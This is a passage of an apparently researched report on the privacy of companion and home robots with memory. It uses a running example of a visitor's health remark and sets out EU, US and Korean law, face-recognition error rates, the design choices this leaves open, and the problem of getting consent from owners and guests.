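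Paul has no contract either. The maker could argue that it has a legitimate interest in giving Maria a robot that can follow her life, and if the entry read "Paul likes fishing", that argument might satisfy Article 6. But the entry records his illness, and health is one of the special categories of data in Article 9, along with religion, political opinions, sexual orientation and biometric data used to identify someone. Article 9 forbids processing such data unless an exception applies, and legitimate interest is not one of them. There is an exception for data that people have manifestly made public themselves, but telling a friend over lunch would hardly count. In practice, the maker would need Paul's explicit consent.

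If a robot asks Maria "Shall I remember that Paul is ill?", her agreement is a sensible safeguard, and it may be all the law requires if the memory never leaves her robot. But once the robot's maker holds the entry, Maria's consent cannot replace Paul's.

Even for owners, pressing a single button may not be enough to give valid consent. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that an owner could give explicit consent by pressing "I Agree" under terms of use that mention personal data, and that this would arguably cover a phone call in which she discusses her health with her doctor. The EDPB is stricter, distinguishing agreement to a contract from consent under the GDPR and expecting a separate choice for each purpose. Both reject implied or accidental consent. Horstmann and colleagues add that consent has to come before the recording, so the maker can't fix the entry about Paul by asking for his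 consent on his next visit.

A 2023 CJEU ruling against Meta leaves a maker little room to argue that it never wanted to know about Paul's health and received the remark only as part of the conversation. If a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at the time of collection, the prohibition applies to the whole batch, even if only one item is sensitive, unless an exception applies. The case was about tracking people across websites and apps, so lawyers could dispute how far it applies to a kitchen microphone. A maker that stores full transcripts would find it hardest to argue that its situation is different.

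### Storing less by default

Even with a valid legal ground, a controller may process only the data its purpose requires, under the principle of data minimisation. The EDPB recommends that designers filter out background voices, and it advises against analysing people's speech for signs of their mental state or possible illness. A commercial robot that attached an emotion score to every memory, as the research robot Kim does, would be hard to reconcile with that advice.

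Data protection law also limits how long a company may keep personal data. This rule, called storage limitation, fits awkwardly with a product sold on its ability to remember. The EDPB says that, by default, a company should delete personal data once the assistant has answered, unless it has a legal ground to keep them for a specific purpose. It rejects the common arrangement in which a company keeps everything indefinitely and gives users a delete button, because the company remains responsible for setting and enforcing a limit. Persistent memory can comply if each kind of entry has a purpose that ends, as a reminder about Maria's hospital appointment does.

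The EDPB also wants companies to delete recordings from mistaken activations as soon as they notice the mistake. For a smart speaker, a mistaken activation is fairly clearly one where nobody said the wake-up phrase. The speaker holds a few seconds of sound on the device while it listens for the phrase, and it sends nothing until it detects a match. Many social robots instead use speech and gaze to estimate whether someone is addressing them, so their designers have to define a mistaken activation themselves. The definition ought to include activations triggered by a guest's remark to the host.

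Article 25 requires controllers to build these principles into their systems and default settings. The EDPB describes a privacy-friendly assistant as one that stores no voice data or record of commands by default. A robot with persistent memory has to store more than this, but it can ship with its memory of other people turned off.

Horstmann and colleagues designed a companion app for a robot that, by default, would not approach or talk to visitors and would have low "curiosity" about its owner. Owners could lock rooms against the robot and delete what it had learned. Ten students examined printed screens of the app and rated statements about it from -2 (disagree) to 2 (agree). They found the display of their data clear (1.7 on average), but were less sure that storage and processing were transparent (0.6). These ratings are weak evidence about homes with visitors, since the students had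 no robot in front of them and the design assumed that the owner lived alone. In the researchers' view, a maker that expects people to put the robot to sleep whenever someone visits is shifting the controller's responsibility onto the people the law is supposed to protect.

A controller must also carry out a data protection impact assessment before starting processing that is likely to pose a high risk. The EDPB considers it very likely that voice assistants need one, because they combine new technology with sensitive data and vulnerable users. In the assessment, the controller has to describe and justify the processing, and set out the risks to everyone affected, including guests in the case of a home robot, and the measures to reduce those risks. The GDPR does not oblige a company to publish its assessment, but a care home or school can ask to see it before buying a robot. If it mentions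 only "users", the company may not have considered the risks to other people.

### What Maria and Paul can ask for

Maria can demand a copy of her data, including recordings and transcripts. The EDPB doubts that a company can meet this duty by pointing her to the history in its app, which usually shows only part of the data the company holds. The robot's guesses about her are also her personal data, so if it has inferred that she distrusts her family, she can have that corrected. When she asks for erasure, the company must delete the transcript as well as the recording, though it may keep what another law requires, such as proof of a purchase. It does not have to delete a model it has already trained on her data with her consent, but after she withdraws that consent, it may not use the data for further training.

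In principle, Paul has the same rights. The EDPB wants people without accounts to be able to exercise their rights, ideally by speaking to the device, but Paul must know that the entry exists before he can do so. Companies should inform such people by the time the processing starts, which the EDPB admits "could be especially difficult to fulfil in practice".

Its guidelines also divide users into three groups: people who registered, people who knowingly talk to someone else's assistant, and people who activate one by accident. Paul was talking to Maria, so he fits none of these groups well. The closest passage in the guidelines is about background noise that contains other people's voices. The GDPR still protects him, because it applies to anyone whose data a controller holds, but a company that designs its procedures around the three groups could easily overlook him.

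If he finds out anyway and writes to the maker, the company has no account to match him to, and the entry may identify him only by his first name. The company could ask whose house he visited and when. If it asked for a voice sample, it would be collecting biometric data to delete one sentence. It could let him ask the robot directly, but the EDPB warns that without authentication, anyone near a device could read or erase other people's data. A robot that answered "What do you know about Paul?" for any guest would reveal his diagnosis.

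His rights can also conflict with Maria's. She may want a copy of the lunch conversation, which mentions his illness, while he wants the company to delete it. Under Article 15, her right to a copy must not adversely affect the rights of others, and the EDPB applies the same principle to every user's rights. A maker that stored the conversation as one block of text will struggle to satisfy both. If it stored a separate entry for each person, it could delete his and keep hers.

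### What the Data Act adds for buyers

The EU Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, gives people who own or rent a connected product rights over the data it generates. Before a sale, the seller must tell the buyer what kind of data the product can generate and roughly how much, whether it stores the data on the device or a remote server, how long the company intends to keep it, and how the user can retrieve or erase it. Robot advertisements tend to leave this information out. Products placed on the market after 12 September 2026 must also make their data directly accessible to the user by default, where this is relevant and technically feasible.

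The Act covers data from the product's use but not what a company infers from them, so a memory entry such as "lonely on Sundays" falls outside it, although the GDPR still applies to that entry. The Act's access duties generally do not apply to products from independent small companies, which may include the makers of some desk robots.

Paul does not benefit directly from the Act because he is not a user as the Act defines the term. He still has some protection if Maria requests data that include personal data about him. The company may give her those data only if it has a valid legal basis under the GDPR, and for data about his illness it would also need an Article 9 exception.

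### Italy's decision against the maker of Replika

Regulators have already applied the GDPR to Replika, a companion chatbot app with no physical body. The US company Luka offers it as a friend or romantic partner. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data. It fined the company €5 million in April 2025.

The Garante found that Luka had not properly identified the legal grounds for its various uses of people's data and that its privacy policy was inadequate. The company said minors could not use Replika, but at the time of the 2023 order it had no way of checking ages, and the Garante still found faults in the checks it introduced later. The Garante also opened a separate inquiry into how Luka had trained the model behind the service.

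The decision shows that a robot maker needs to have a legal ground for each use of its robot's memory before launch, even if the company is based outside the EU. It is less help to Paul because it concerned people who had chosen to talk to Replika. The Garante did not have to decide what Luka owed to the friends and relatives those people talked about.

### Proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR, the ePrivacy Directive and the Data Act in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, decide on it as equals, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. The Council announced its position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that negotiations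 between the institutions can begin only once Parliament has agreed on its own position. In mid-November, Turki (2026) still described the GDPR changes as plans in netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* coverage. The existing rules therefore still apply in December 2026.

The most important dispute for robot memory is over what counts as personal data. According to White, under the Commission's proposal information would not necessarily be personal just because someone could use it to identify a person. A model supplier that received "Paul has Parkinson's" without a surname might then have argued that the GDPR did not apply to it. The Council kept the current definition after the EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor objected to the change.

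The Council does want to loosen other rules. White reports that the Council's text would let companies use sensitive data for AI training and biometric verification, subject to safeguards, and would add exceptions to the ePrivacy Directive's consent requirement. Depending on the final wording, a maker might find it easier to train a model on recordings that include Paul's remark, but that alone would not give the maker a legal ground for keeping the remark in the robot's memory.

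Parliament may take a more protective line. According to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026), a June draft from two parliamentary committees largely preserved the safeguards for people's data rights and added oversight provisions to the Data Act. Turki reports that a European Trade Union Institute study concluded that the Commission's proposal would weaken employees' data rights. This matters to paid carers because an agency could use a robot's records to check on their work.

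### How the United States differs

The United States has no general federal privacy statute. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can act against unfair or deceptive practices, and its privacy cases often involve companies that broke their own promises. About twenty states have general privacy laws, most covering only businesses above a certain size.

Paul's rights under state law can depend on how the law is worded. Californians can ask a business to delete personal information that it collected from them. If Paul mentioned his illness within the robot's hearing, he can argue that the maker collected that information from him, but if Maria told the robot later, he probably has no right to have it deleted. Virginia's law also covers data that a company obtained about a person, so it wouldn't matter there who told the robot. Washington State has a separate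 law on health data, the My Health My Data Act, which has no exemption for small companies. It requires consent to collect health data unless the data are necessary for something the person concerned has requested, so Paul's position there is close to what it would be in Europe. Some states also have laws on face and voice templates.

The FTC's Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) rule protects children under 13. Online services aimed at young children, and companies that know they are dealing with a child under 13, must obtain verifiable consent from a parent before collecting the child's personal information. The FTC amended the rule in 2025, and companies have had to comply with most of the changes since 22 April 2026.

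Parents must now give separate consent before a company discloses their child's information to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The FTC says that disclosure for training AI is not integral. Companies may keep the information only as long as reasonably necessary for the specific purpose they collected it for, never indefinitely, and must publish a written retention policy. They do not need parental consent for a recording of a child's voice that they use only to answer a request and delete immediately afterwards. A talking toy without a memory might qualify for this exception, but one that stores what children say needs their parents' consent.

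A parent who owns such a toy can consent only for their own child. If the child's friend talks to it, the friend's parents have to consent. COPPA does not protect adults such as Paul.

In 2023, the FTC alleged that Amazon kept children's Alexa voice recordings indefinitely by default, and that when parents asked for deletion, it failed to delete the transcripts from all of its databases. Amazon denied breaking the law but agreed to pay $25 million. The settlement also required it to delete inactive child accounts and barred it from improving its products with data that people had asked it to delete.

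A 2025 case involved an actual robot, but not its memory. The Chinese company Apitor sells programmable robot toys for children aged 6 to 14, and its Android app required users to turn on location sharing. According to the FTC, the app included another company's software, which collected children's precise locations without their parents' consent. Apitor agreed to a $500,000 penalty, which the settlement suspended because the company could not afford it. The settlement also required Apitor to make sure that third-party software in its products complies with COPPA. A maker that uses other companies' components in its robot therefore has to know what data each component collects.

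### South Korea's rule on moving cameras

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act addresses bystanders directly. Since September 2023, it has included rules for cameras that people wear or carry, or that are mounted on something that moves, such as a robot. Anyone who operates such a camera for business in a public place must make the filming apparent, for example with a light, a sound or a sign. They may film passers-by if they have an ordinary legal ground such as consent, or if they clearly indicated the filming and the person did not refuse. In the second case, the filming must also stay within reasonable limits and not unfairly infringe the person's rights. The Act bans filming in places such as toilets and changing rooms, with exceptions for emergencies.

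This rule would suit the airport guide robots that photographed travellers without a visible privacy policy, although someone hurrying past may not notice the signal or know how to refuse. It would not apply to Maria's robot, because her kitchen is not a public place, she is not running a business, and the rule covers images, whereas the robot kept a spoken remark.

### Whether these laws fit robots

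Callander, Ramírez-Duque and Foster (2024), in *Navigating the Human-Robot Interaction Landscape*, treat the GDPR as a sound basis for robot design and use it to develop guidelines for physical, informational, psychological and social privacy. They recommend cameras that are off by default, local storage for sensitive conversations, and a robot that drops its personalised behaviour around people who are not on an approved list. The guidelines come from a literature review, were not tested on a robot, and are mainly about users. Local storage is good for security, but it can also leave a visitor with nobody to hold responsible.

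Data protection law does little about the loss of solitude that worries Calo. Horstmann and colleagues class a robot rolling into the bathroom while its owner is undressing as more an invasion of privacy than a data protection matter. The owner has few grounds for complaint under the GDPR if the robot records nothing.

A law written without robots in mind can also apply to them. An EU proposal against child sexual abuse material would regulate messaging services. In *From Chat Control to Robot Control*, Akalin and Giaretta (2026) argue that it defines these services broadly enough to include robots that connect people, such as one through which an absent pupil attends school. The Council dropped mandatory scanning from its version in December 2025, but Akalin and Giaretta expect the remaining duty to assess and reduce risks to push companies towards monitoring anyway. Their argument is strongest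 for robots whose main function is to carry calls. A companion that only talks to its owner does not connect people, and the definition excludes services in which communication is a minor extra.

Paul's legal protection depends on where the memory is stored. If it is on the maker's servers, the GDPR gives him strong rights, but nobody tells him he needs them. Regulators could address this under existing law by asking makers how they inform guests. If the memory is only on Maria's robot, the gap is in the law itself. EU product rules require internet-connected radio equipment to have privacy safeguards, but only for "the user and the subscriber", which excludes Paul.

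Lawmakers could close this gap by narrowing the household exemption, but then Maria would need a legal ground for what she keeps in her own kitchen, and perhaps for her diary too. Turning Recital 78's encouragement into a duty on producers would be less intrusive. Every robot would then have to signal when it is storing what a guest says and give the guest a way to refuse, wherever the memory is kept.

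## Deciding whom the robot may recognise

A robot can keep its memories of different people separate only if it can tell who is speaking. Many makers use face or voice recognition for this. *Is it always watching?* (Bell, Kwesi and colleagues, 2025) lists features from five home robots found on Amazon in early 2024, including both kinds of recognition. A robot could instead ask people who they are, so a maker needs a reason to recognise them automatically, particularly since the software scans visitors as well as the people who set it up.

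### How recognition works

The US National Academies' report *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) describes three pieces of software that run in sequence. When Maria walks into the kitchen, a detector finds her face in the camera image and shrinks it to a square, perhaps 112 pixels on each side. A neural network then converts the pixels into a biometric template. Finally, a comparator checks this template against the one the robot stored when Maria enrolled and calculates a similarity score, often between 0 and 1.

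Two photographs of the same face always differ a little in light, expression or angle, so the software can't require an exact match as it would with a password. It accepts a match if the similarity score reaches a set threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.7. If Maria's new template scores 0.82 against her stored one and 0.35 against her daughter's, the robot greets her as Maria. If both scores were below 0.7, it would treat her as a stranger.

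Someone has to choose that threshold. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a presentation from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes it as how a system's owner carries out a policy. Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate but raises the false non-match rate, which is the share of comparisons between two images of the same person that the system wrongly rejects.

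Voice recognition follows the same steps. The software finds a stretch of speech, computes a template of how the voice sounds, and compares it with stored templates. Speech recognition is a separate process that turns sound into words, so a robot can understand what Paul says without identifying him. Short answers, colds and noisy kitchens make voices harder to recognise.

If a user says "It's Maria", the robot can check her against a single stored template, which engineers call verification. If she says nothing, the robot has to compare her with everyone it has enrolled, which engineers call a search. A robot that greets people by name as they come through the door is running searches.

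### Why the robot also scans visitors

Paul never enrolled, but the robot usually can't determine that until it has computed a template of his face and compared it with those of Maria, her daughter and everyone else enrolled. When a maker advertises a robot that recognises only family members, it is describing whose templates the robot stores, and the robot still scans everyone who comes into view.

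A designer can avoid this by stopping after detection, which finds a face without identifying whose it is. Detection is enough for a robot to turn towards someone or avoid bumping into them. The designer can also have the robot run recognition only when an enrolled person asks for it with a phrase or a button. The robot then analyses Paul's face only if he happens to be in view at that moment.

If the robot does compute his template, it can delete the template a fraction of a second later, though a log entry such as "unknown person, 13:05" may still record his visit. Some designers will want to keep the template so that the robot can recognise him next time, but this amounts to enrolling him under a label like "visitor 14" without asking. The National Academies warn that someone can, with some difficulty, turn a template back into an image resembling the original face, and that a template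 can reveal other facts such as the person's sex.

### How many false recognitions to expect

Suppose a robot has enrolled 8 people, and unenrolled visitors come to the house 300 times a year, one at a time. The false match rate is 1 in 10,000. Each search compares the visitor with 8 templates, so the chance that it produces a false match is about 8 in 10,000. With one search per visit, the expected number of false recognitions is

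300 × 8 × 1/10,000 = 0.24 a year,

or about one every four years.

A robot that looks for faces continually, say once every 18 seconds, will run 200 searches during an hour's lunch. If errors were independent, their expected number would be 200 times as large, or 48 a year.

The 200 searches are not independent, because they all involve the same visitor, often in the same chair and the same light. If Paul looks nothing like anyone enrolled, almost all of his searches will correctly find no match. If he closely resembles Maria's brother, many will match, and will probably do so again on his next visit. The 48 errors would then be concentrated on a few people.

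A more useful measure is the number of visits in which at least one false recognition occurs. There would be about 44 such visits a year if the errors were fully independent, and 0.24 if all 200 searches in a visit always gave the same answer. The actual number is somewhere between these and can't be calculated from the false match rate alone, so the maker has to measure it by running the robot among people who are not enrolled. Requiring several matches in a row before the robot acts will help less than it seems to, because a visitor who resembles an enrolled person may pass every time.

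### What NIST has measured

The figure of 1 in 10,000 is only an assumption. Apple claims a chance of about 1 in 1,000,000 for Face ID, which unlocks its phones, but warns that the chance is higher for twins, siblings who look alike and children under 13.

In *FRTE Demographics*, NIST compares how algorithms submitted by developers perform across demographic groups. It sets each algorithm's threshold to give an overall false match rate of 0.00003, or about 1 in 33,000. It then measures the rate among pairs of people of the same sex, age group and region of birth, using good frontal portraits. These pairs look more alike than random ones, so the algorithm confuses them more often. In Grother's results for one algorithm, the rates marked for men aged 20 to 35 range from 1 in 24,000 to 1 in 1,550, depending on where the men were born. Another algorithm at the same setting wrongly matched roughly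 1 pair in 150 for some combinations of age, sex and birthplace.

The table applies some of these rates to the household with 8 enrolled people and 300 visits a year.

| False match rate | False recognitions a year, one search per visit | With 200 searches per visit, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0024 | 0.48 |
| 1 in 24,000 | 0.1 | 20 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.24 | 48 |
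| 1 in 1,550 | 1.5 | 310 |

A family home is closer to the bottom of this table than a maker might hope. NIST notes that differences between groups grow when the people enrolled and the people searched belong to the same group, and many of a home's visitors are relatives of the people who live there. Maria's sister is the guest the robot is most likely to mistake for Maria, and she is also one of the most frequent visitors.

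Robots also take worse pictures of faces than passport offices do. Grother shows that false matches rise when an image has very low resolution or the head is turned to the side. A desk robot sees faces from below, and a robot across the room may capture only a few dozen pixels of a face. The software should refuse to compare faces that are too small in the image or turned too far from the camera.

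A strict threshold has little downside for a home robot. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports on a submission that ranked 112th out of more than 350 in a NIST test with border photographs. At a false match rate of 1 in 1,000,000, it still missed only 1.08% of true matches. A robot would miss more in a dim kitchen, but it can look again a few seconds later, and a late greeting does Maria no harm.

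Makers should also keep the algorithm up to date. Grother compares two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2024 and 2025 matched them strongly, while two from 2014 failed to match them. A robot that a family keeps for a decade needs replacement software. Its maker may also have to ask people to enrol again, because an old template may not work with a new algorithm.

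### What a false match does to the memory

Suppose Maria's sister Elena visits, and the robot mistakes her for Maria and asks how the hospital appointment went. Elena didn't know about the appointment, and Maria may have chosen not to tell her.

The error can also add false information to Maria's record. If Elena answers that she has been sleeping badly since her divorce, the robot stores this under Maria's name. The mistaken greeting is brief, but this entry can affect Maria's conversations for months, and if Maria's daughter can read the account, she will see it as a fact about her mother. The robot gives no sign of the error, because its software proceeds exactly as it would after a correct match.

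A designer can reduce the harm from mistaken recognition by requiring a stronger match for riskier actions. A weak match might be enough for "Good morning", which is harmless if the robot says it to the wrong person. The robot should need a strong match and some other confirmation before it mentions anyone's health. It can also leave a new memory unassigned when the match is doubtful, and delete it if nobody confirms whose it is.

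A robot should require more than a face match, however strong, before giving access to a sensitive record. Grother points out that faces are easy to copy because people post them on social media, and that an impostor can hold a photograph up to a camera.

### Article 9 and the people who never enrolled

The GDPR treats an ordinary photograph of Paul as personal data. The photograph becomes biometric data when software processes it in a way that can single him out, for example by computing a template. If the purpose is to identify someone uniquely, Article 9 applies, as it does to data about Paul's illness, and the maker will usually need explicit consent.

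Maria can give that consent when she enrols. The EDPB's 2020 guidelines on video devices suggest that the maker needs Paul's consent too, even if it only wants to establish that he isn't Maria. The EDPB considered a very similar case, in which a hotel uses face recognition to alert its manager when a VIP arrives. The VIPs have all explicitly consented, but the EDPB concluded that the system is unlawful unless every other guest it scans has consented too. Deleting Paul's template at once makes the intrusion smaller, but the robot has still processed his biometric data.

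The guidelines do not bind courts, and a court might treat a kitchen differently from a hotel lobby. If the templates never leave Maria's robot and its maker can't access them, the household exemption may also cover her. Care homes and schools cannot rely on that exemption. Consent is also harder to obtain there, because some residents cannot give it and pupils may not feel free to refuse. In 2019, Sweden's data protection authority fined a school board that had used face recognition to record attendance. The families had agreed, but the authority held their consent invalid because pupils depend on their school.

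### Illinois's biometric law

The US law that makers fear most is Illinois's 2008 Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), which covers face geometry and voiceprints and lets individuals sue. According to *G.T. v. Samsung Electronics America* on FindLaw, a company that possesses biometric data must publish a retention policy. It must destroy the data once the original purpose for collecting it has been met or within three years of the person's last interaction with the company, whichever comes first. Before collecting anyone's data, the company must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and obtain a written release.

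The Illinois General Assembly's *Right of action* lets a person recover $1,000 for a negligent violation of the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or their actual losses if these are greater, plus legal fees. An amendment in August 2024 limited this to one recovery per person when a company collects the same identifier repeatedly by the same method. Inside Privacy's *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively* explains that the amendment overturned an Illinois Supreme Court decision in a case against the restaurant chain White Castle. Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court applied the limit in April 2026 to lawsuits that were already pending when Illinois changed the law.

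The amendment greatly reduces the potential liability for a robot that scans continually. Suppose the 300 visits in the earlier example come from 60 different people and the robot searches for a match 200 times per visit, or 60,000 times a year. Before the amendment, at $1,000 a scan, one household could in theory have produced claims of $60 million. With one recovery per person, the total is now $60,000, which is still far more than any company earns from selling one robot. If the robot collects both faces and voices, the company might owe each visitor twice, since the limit applies only when the same identifier is collected by the same method.

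### Why Sony kept aibo out of Illinois

Sony's robot dog aibo has a camera in its nose, and according to Fortune (2018) it can recognise up to 100 faces and respond differently to each person depending on how they have treated it. Robotics Law Journal (2019) describes a feature called Aibo Patrol, which logs the dog's interactions with each face it recognises.

When Sony (2018) launched this version of its robot dog in the United States at $2,899.99, it announced that the dog was not for sale or use in Illinois. The exclusion still applied when Sony (2024) brought out a new colour, and by then it also covered Baltimore. JD Supra's *Biometric Data Privacy* quotes Sony's support page, which says the facial-recognition data "may constitute" biometric information under Illinois law. It adds that getting permission from every person who meets the dog would be difficult if not impossible.

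Sony's decision completely protects the people of Illinois from aibo, but it also denies the product to families who would have signed a release. Sony could have sold a version there with recognition turned off. It presumably judged that a robot dog that treats everyone alike was not worth selling, which suggests that recognition can be central to a companion's appeal.

### Templates on the owner's own device

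More recent rulings offer makers another way to sell in Illinois. In the Illinois Appellate Court's *Barnett v. Apple Inc* (2022), three people sued over the fingerprint and face features that unlock Apple's devices. They accepted that the features were optional, that the templates stayed on users' own devices and that users could delete them at any time. But they argued that Apple possessed the data because it owned and updated the software. The court held that possession means control and that the plaintiffs' argument "equates the product with the company". Apple supplied the tools, and users captured their own biometric data with them.

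Barnett concerned people who had enrolled themselves. G.T. v. Samsung, which a federal appeals court decided on 7 August 2026, is closer to the situation of visitors. Samsung's Gallery app scans every photograph users save, makes a template of each face and groups the pictures by person. The plaintiffs said users couldn't turn this off. The court still dismissed the case, because nothing in the complaint suggested that Samsung could access, modify or use the templates. It wrote that BIPA does not cover a device someone uses to photograph "friends, family, and other passersby" if the templates stay on the device.

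Mayer Brown's *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Does Not Reach Biometric Data That Remains* (2026), a law firm's commentary, advises that a company lowers its risk if its product creates and stores biometric data only on the user's device, sends none of it to any server, and gives the company no way to access it. The firm also recommends letting users disable the feature and delete the data, and suggests that companies still consider notices and consent where feasible.

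A robot maker should be careful about relying on the Samsung ruling, because it binds only federal courts in that circuit and Illinois's supreme court could disagree. The judges also stressed that phone users choose to take pictures, whereas a robot may photograph whoever walks past while its owner is upstairs. A visitor's lawyer could reasonably argue that the maker did more than supply a tool, because it programmed the robot to take those pictures.

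The defence also no longer applies if templates leave the robot. The court in Barnett described an earlier suit that an Illinois judge had allowed to proceed. The suit alleged that Apple's assistant Siri had sent voiceprints to Apple's servers.

The two rulings raise the question of whether a robot's owner needs consent from the people it recognises, which neither ruling had to decide. If the user captures the data and the maker doesn't, Maria may need Paul's written release, since BIPA's definition of a private entity includes individuals. Few people would sue a friend over this, but an Illinois care home that runs its own robots should take the possibility seriously.

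### What recognition is good for

Sony, quoted by Trusted Reviews, says an aibo learns to behave differently with different people "in order to mimic the behaviour of an actual pet". This makes the robot dog more charming, but that alone is a weak reason to scan guests without their consent.

The reasons for recognising individuals are stronger in care settings. A robot that reminds people to take their medicine must not remind the wrong resident, and someone with dementia may not reliably give their name when asked. In a family, a robot that knows it is talking to a six-year-old can avoid adult subjects and refuse to place orders. A robot that patrols an empty house has to distinguish the owner's son from a burglar.

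Recognition can also protect privacy. If a robot opens Maria's stored memories to anyone who says "I'm Maria", other people can get at them. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *It's like a pet… but my pet doesn't collect data about me*, invited 15 households to design a robot they would be willing to share. Based on those sessions, they recommend several features, including personal profiles that open only after authentication. Household members who want to keep things from one another need some way to prove their identity to the robot, and a face is more convenient than a passcode, especially for people with poor memory or stiff fingers.

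These arguments justify less recognition than makers tend to build. For the medicine reminder, the robot has to confirm one resident's identity at certain times of day, which it can do without watching everyone in the lounge. A parent can switch on a setting that adapts the robot to a child. The robot needs to detect burglars only when nobody is supposed to be at home, so it can leave patrol mode off when the family has guests.

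Recognition is also least dependable for children. Grother lists them among the remaining causes of missed matches, and Apple warns about false matches for under-13s. A school that wants a robot to keep each pupil's progress separate would do better to identify pupils by card.

### Comparing the designs

The table lists five choices. Matching on the device determines where recognition happens, so a maker can combine it with either design that recognises people automatically.

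| Design | What happens to a visitor's face or voice | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| No recognition | The robot makes no template | It can't keep people's memories apart, so it may mention only what anyone present may hear |
| People say who they are | The robot makes no template | Anyone can lie, and some people can't answer reliably |
| Recognise enrolled people and discard other templates at once | The robot makes a template at every search and deletes it | False matches, and in Europe a need for visitors' consent |
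| Match on the device | The template never leaves the robot | A capable processor, and a maker who is harder to hold responsible |
| Recognise everyone | The robot keeps a template and a history for each visitor | The largest record, the most people to ask and the greatest legal risk |

On-device matching should be the minimum for any robot that recognises people. The National Academies note that faster algorithms can run on processors built into cameras, so a maker can't easily claim that recognition requires a data centre. Recognising everyone is very hard to justify in a home, because it makes the robot only slightly friendlier for the owner and reduces the privacy of guests, who gain nothing from it.

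For someone who lives alone, the best choice is often no recognition. The robot can assume it is talking to its owner until it detects another voice, which doesn't require identifying the speaker. It then stops mentioning personal matters until the owner says that the guest has left. Voices on the television will sometimes make it hold back unnecessarily, but that is a much smaller failure than telling Elena about the appointment.

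A family that wants separate memories can combine a spoken name with verification. The robot compares Maria's face or voice with her stored template only after she says "It's Maria". It scans Paul only if he claims to be someone else or is in view when Maria gives her name. It also makes one comparison instead of the eight a search would need, so there are fewer chances of a false match. However, the robot can't greet Maria by name as she walks in, which some buyers will mind a good deal. A maker could let them turn on automatic greetings after explaining that this means scanning their guests.

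In a care home, where residents may not be able to say who they are, a robot could identify them by reading a wristband, without storing a template of anyone's face. Staff would have to make sure that residents wear the right one, and some residents will take theirs off. If the home chooses face recognition instead, it should ask the supplier how often the robot mistook people who weren't enrolled for people who were, in tests with cameras at the robot's height and in rooms like the home's. A false match rate from a laboratory test on passport-style portraits doesn't measure this.

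## Getting agreement from owners, families and visitors

When Maria says "It's Maria", she knows that her robot will use her voice to identify her. She may not know that it will also keep what she says next, draw conclusions from it and send both to a company. Her pressing a button during setup is weak evidence that she agreed to all this, and her daughter and Paul did not press anything.

### What agreement requires

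Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and Horstmann and colleagues point out that people must be able to withdraw it as easily as they gave it. Giving people a document is not enough to inform them. In *Knowledge Isn't Power*, Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) compare this to medicine, where a patient may consent to a "tissue removal" without understanding that the surgeon will remove a whole organ.

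A designer can ask four questions to check whether someone has agreed to a robot's memory. Does the person know that the robot keeps what they say? Do they understand roughly what could happen as a result, including what the company may infer and who can read the record? Can they refuse and still use the robot, or still visit the house? Can they change their mind later?

A robot's social behaviour can mislead people about what they are agreeing to. Berzuk and colleagues note that a robot may close its eyes and seem to stop watching while cameras elsewhere on its body still work. They also cite a robot that got people to disclose intimate information by first telling them "secrets" of its own. They doubt that even well-informed people can always resist such cues. In one experiment they cite, a robot pressed participants to continue with menial tasks, and almost half obeyed even though they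 knew they could quit at any time.

That experiment is about people under pressure in the middle of a task, so it suggests that a robot shouldn't ask for Maria's consent halfway through an emotional conversation. It doesn't show that she can't make a sensible decision about memory settings on a quiet evening. Berzuk and colleagues also compare robot makers with bars, which profit from selling alcohol and so owe their customers a duty of care. On that view, Maria's consent would not excuse a company that used her memories against her.

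### What buyers know about the risks

Bell and colleagues interviewed 19 US adults online in March and April 2024. All of them owned a smart home device and had used an AI chatbot. The interviewers described a home robot and falsely said they were helping a company collect opinions on it. An ethics board had approved the deception, and the researchers explained it to participants afterwards. The interviewers didn't mention privacy until the last part of the interview.

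Nearly all participants brought it up before then. About half were concerned about sound and video recording, and a few about what a robot could infer. One found it "a little bit creepy" that Google knew things she had never told it, and expected a robot to infer even more because it would have more information. Her agreement to be recorded would not cover the robot building a profile of her.

No participant mentioned a risk specific to the AI, such as a model memorising personal details during training and later revealing them to someone else. One said the idea of a social robot was so new that she "wouldn't even know where to begin". Another trusted the US health privacy law HIPAA to protect medical information, but HIPAA covers organisations such as healthcare providers and insurers and does not normally apply to a robot a family buys for itself.

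Some participants were resigned to data collection. One called it "part of the social contract that we have with all these companies", although she also said she would probably feel uncomfortable if someone laid out everything those companies knew. Someone this resigned will press "I agree", but the maker learns little from that. The sample was small and mostly well educated, and public awareness of AI risks may have grown since early 2024. Even so, the participants had more experience with similar technology than many buyers do.

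### Consent as all or nothing

For *Balancing personalization and privacy* (2026), Mannheim, Edan and colleagues interviewed 18 researchers and developers who work on assistive robots for older people. The interviewees named 41 types of data, including facial expressions, sleep, eating and time spent with family. The list combines their answers and doesn't describe any one robot. Those who named any types gave about six each on average, and some items, such as questionnaires, belong to research. But one product manager said that "everything, everything, everything is saved" from a robot's conversations with its user.

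Users had to accept all of this data collection or go without the robot. One interviewee said that people who objected to some of it were not good candidates for the product. The product manager said his company had built in no privacy switches, reasoning that anyone who brings a robot with cameras into the house probably cares less about privacy. He covered the robot's camera with a piece of plastic when he had it in his own home.

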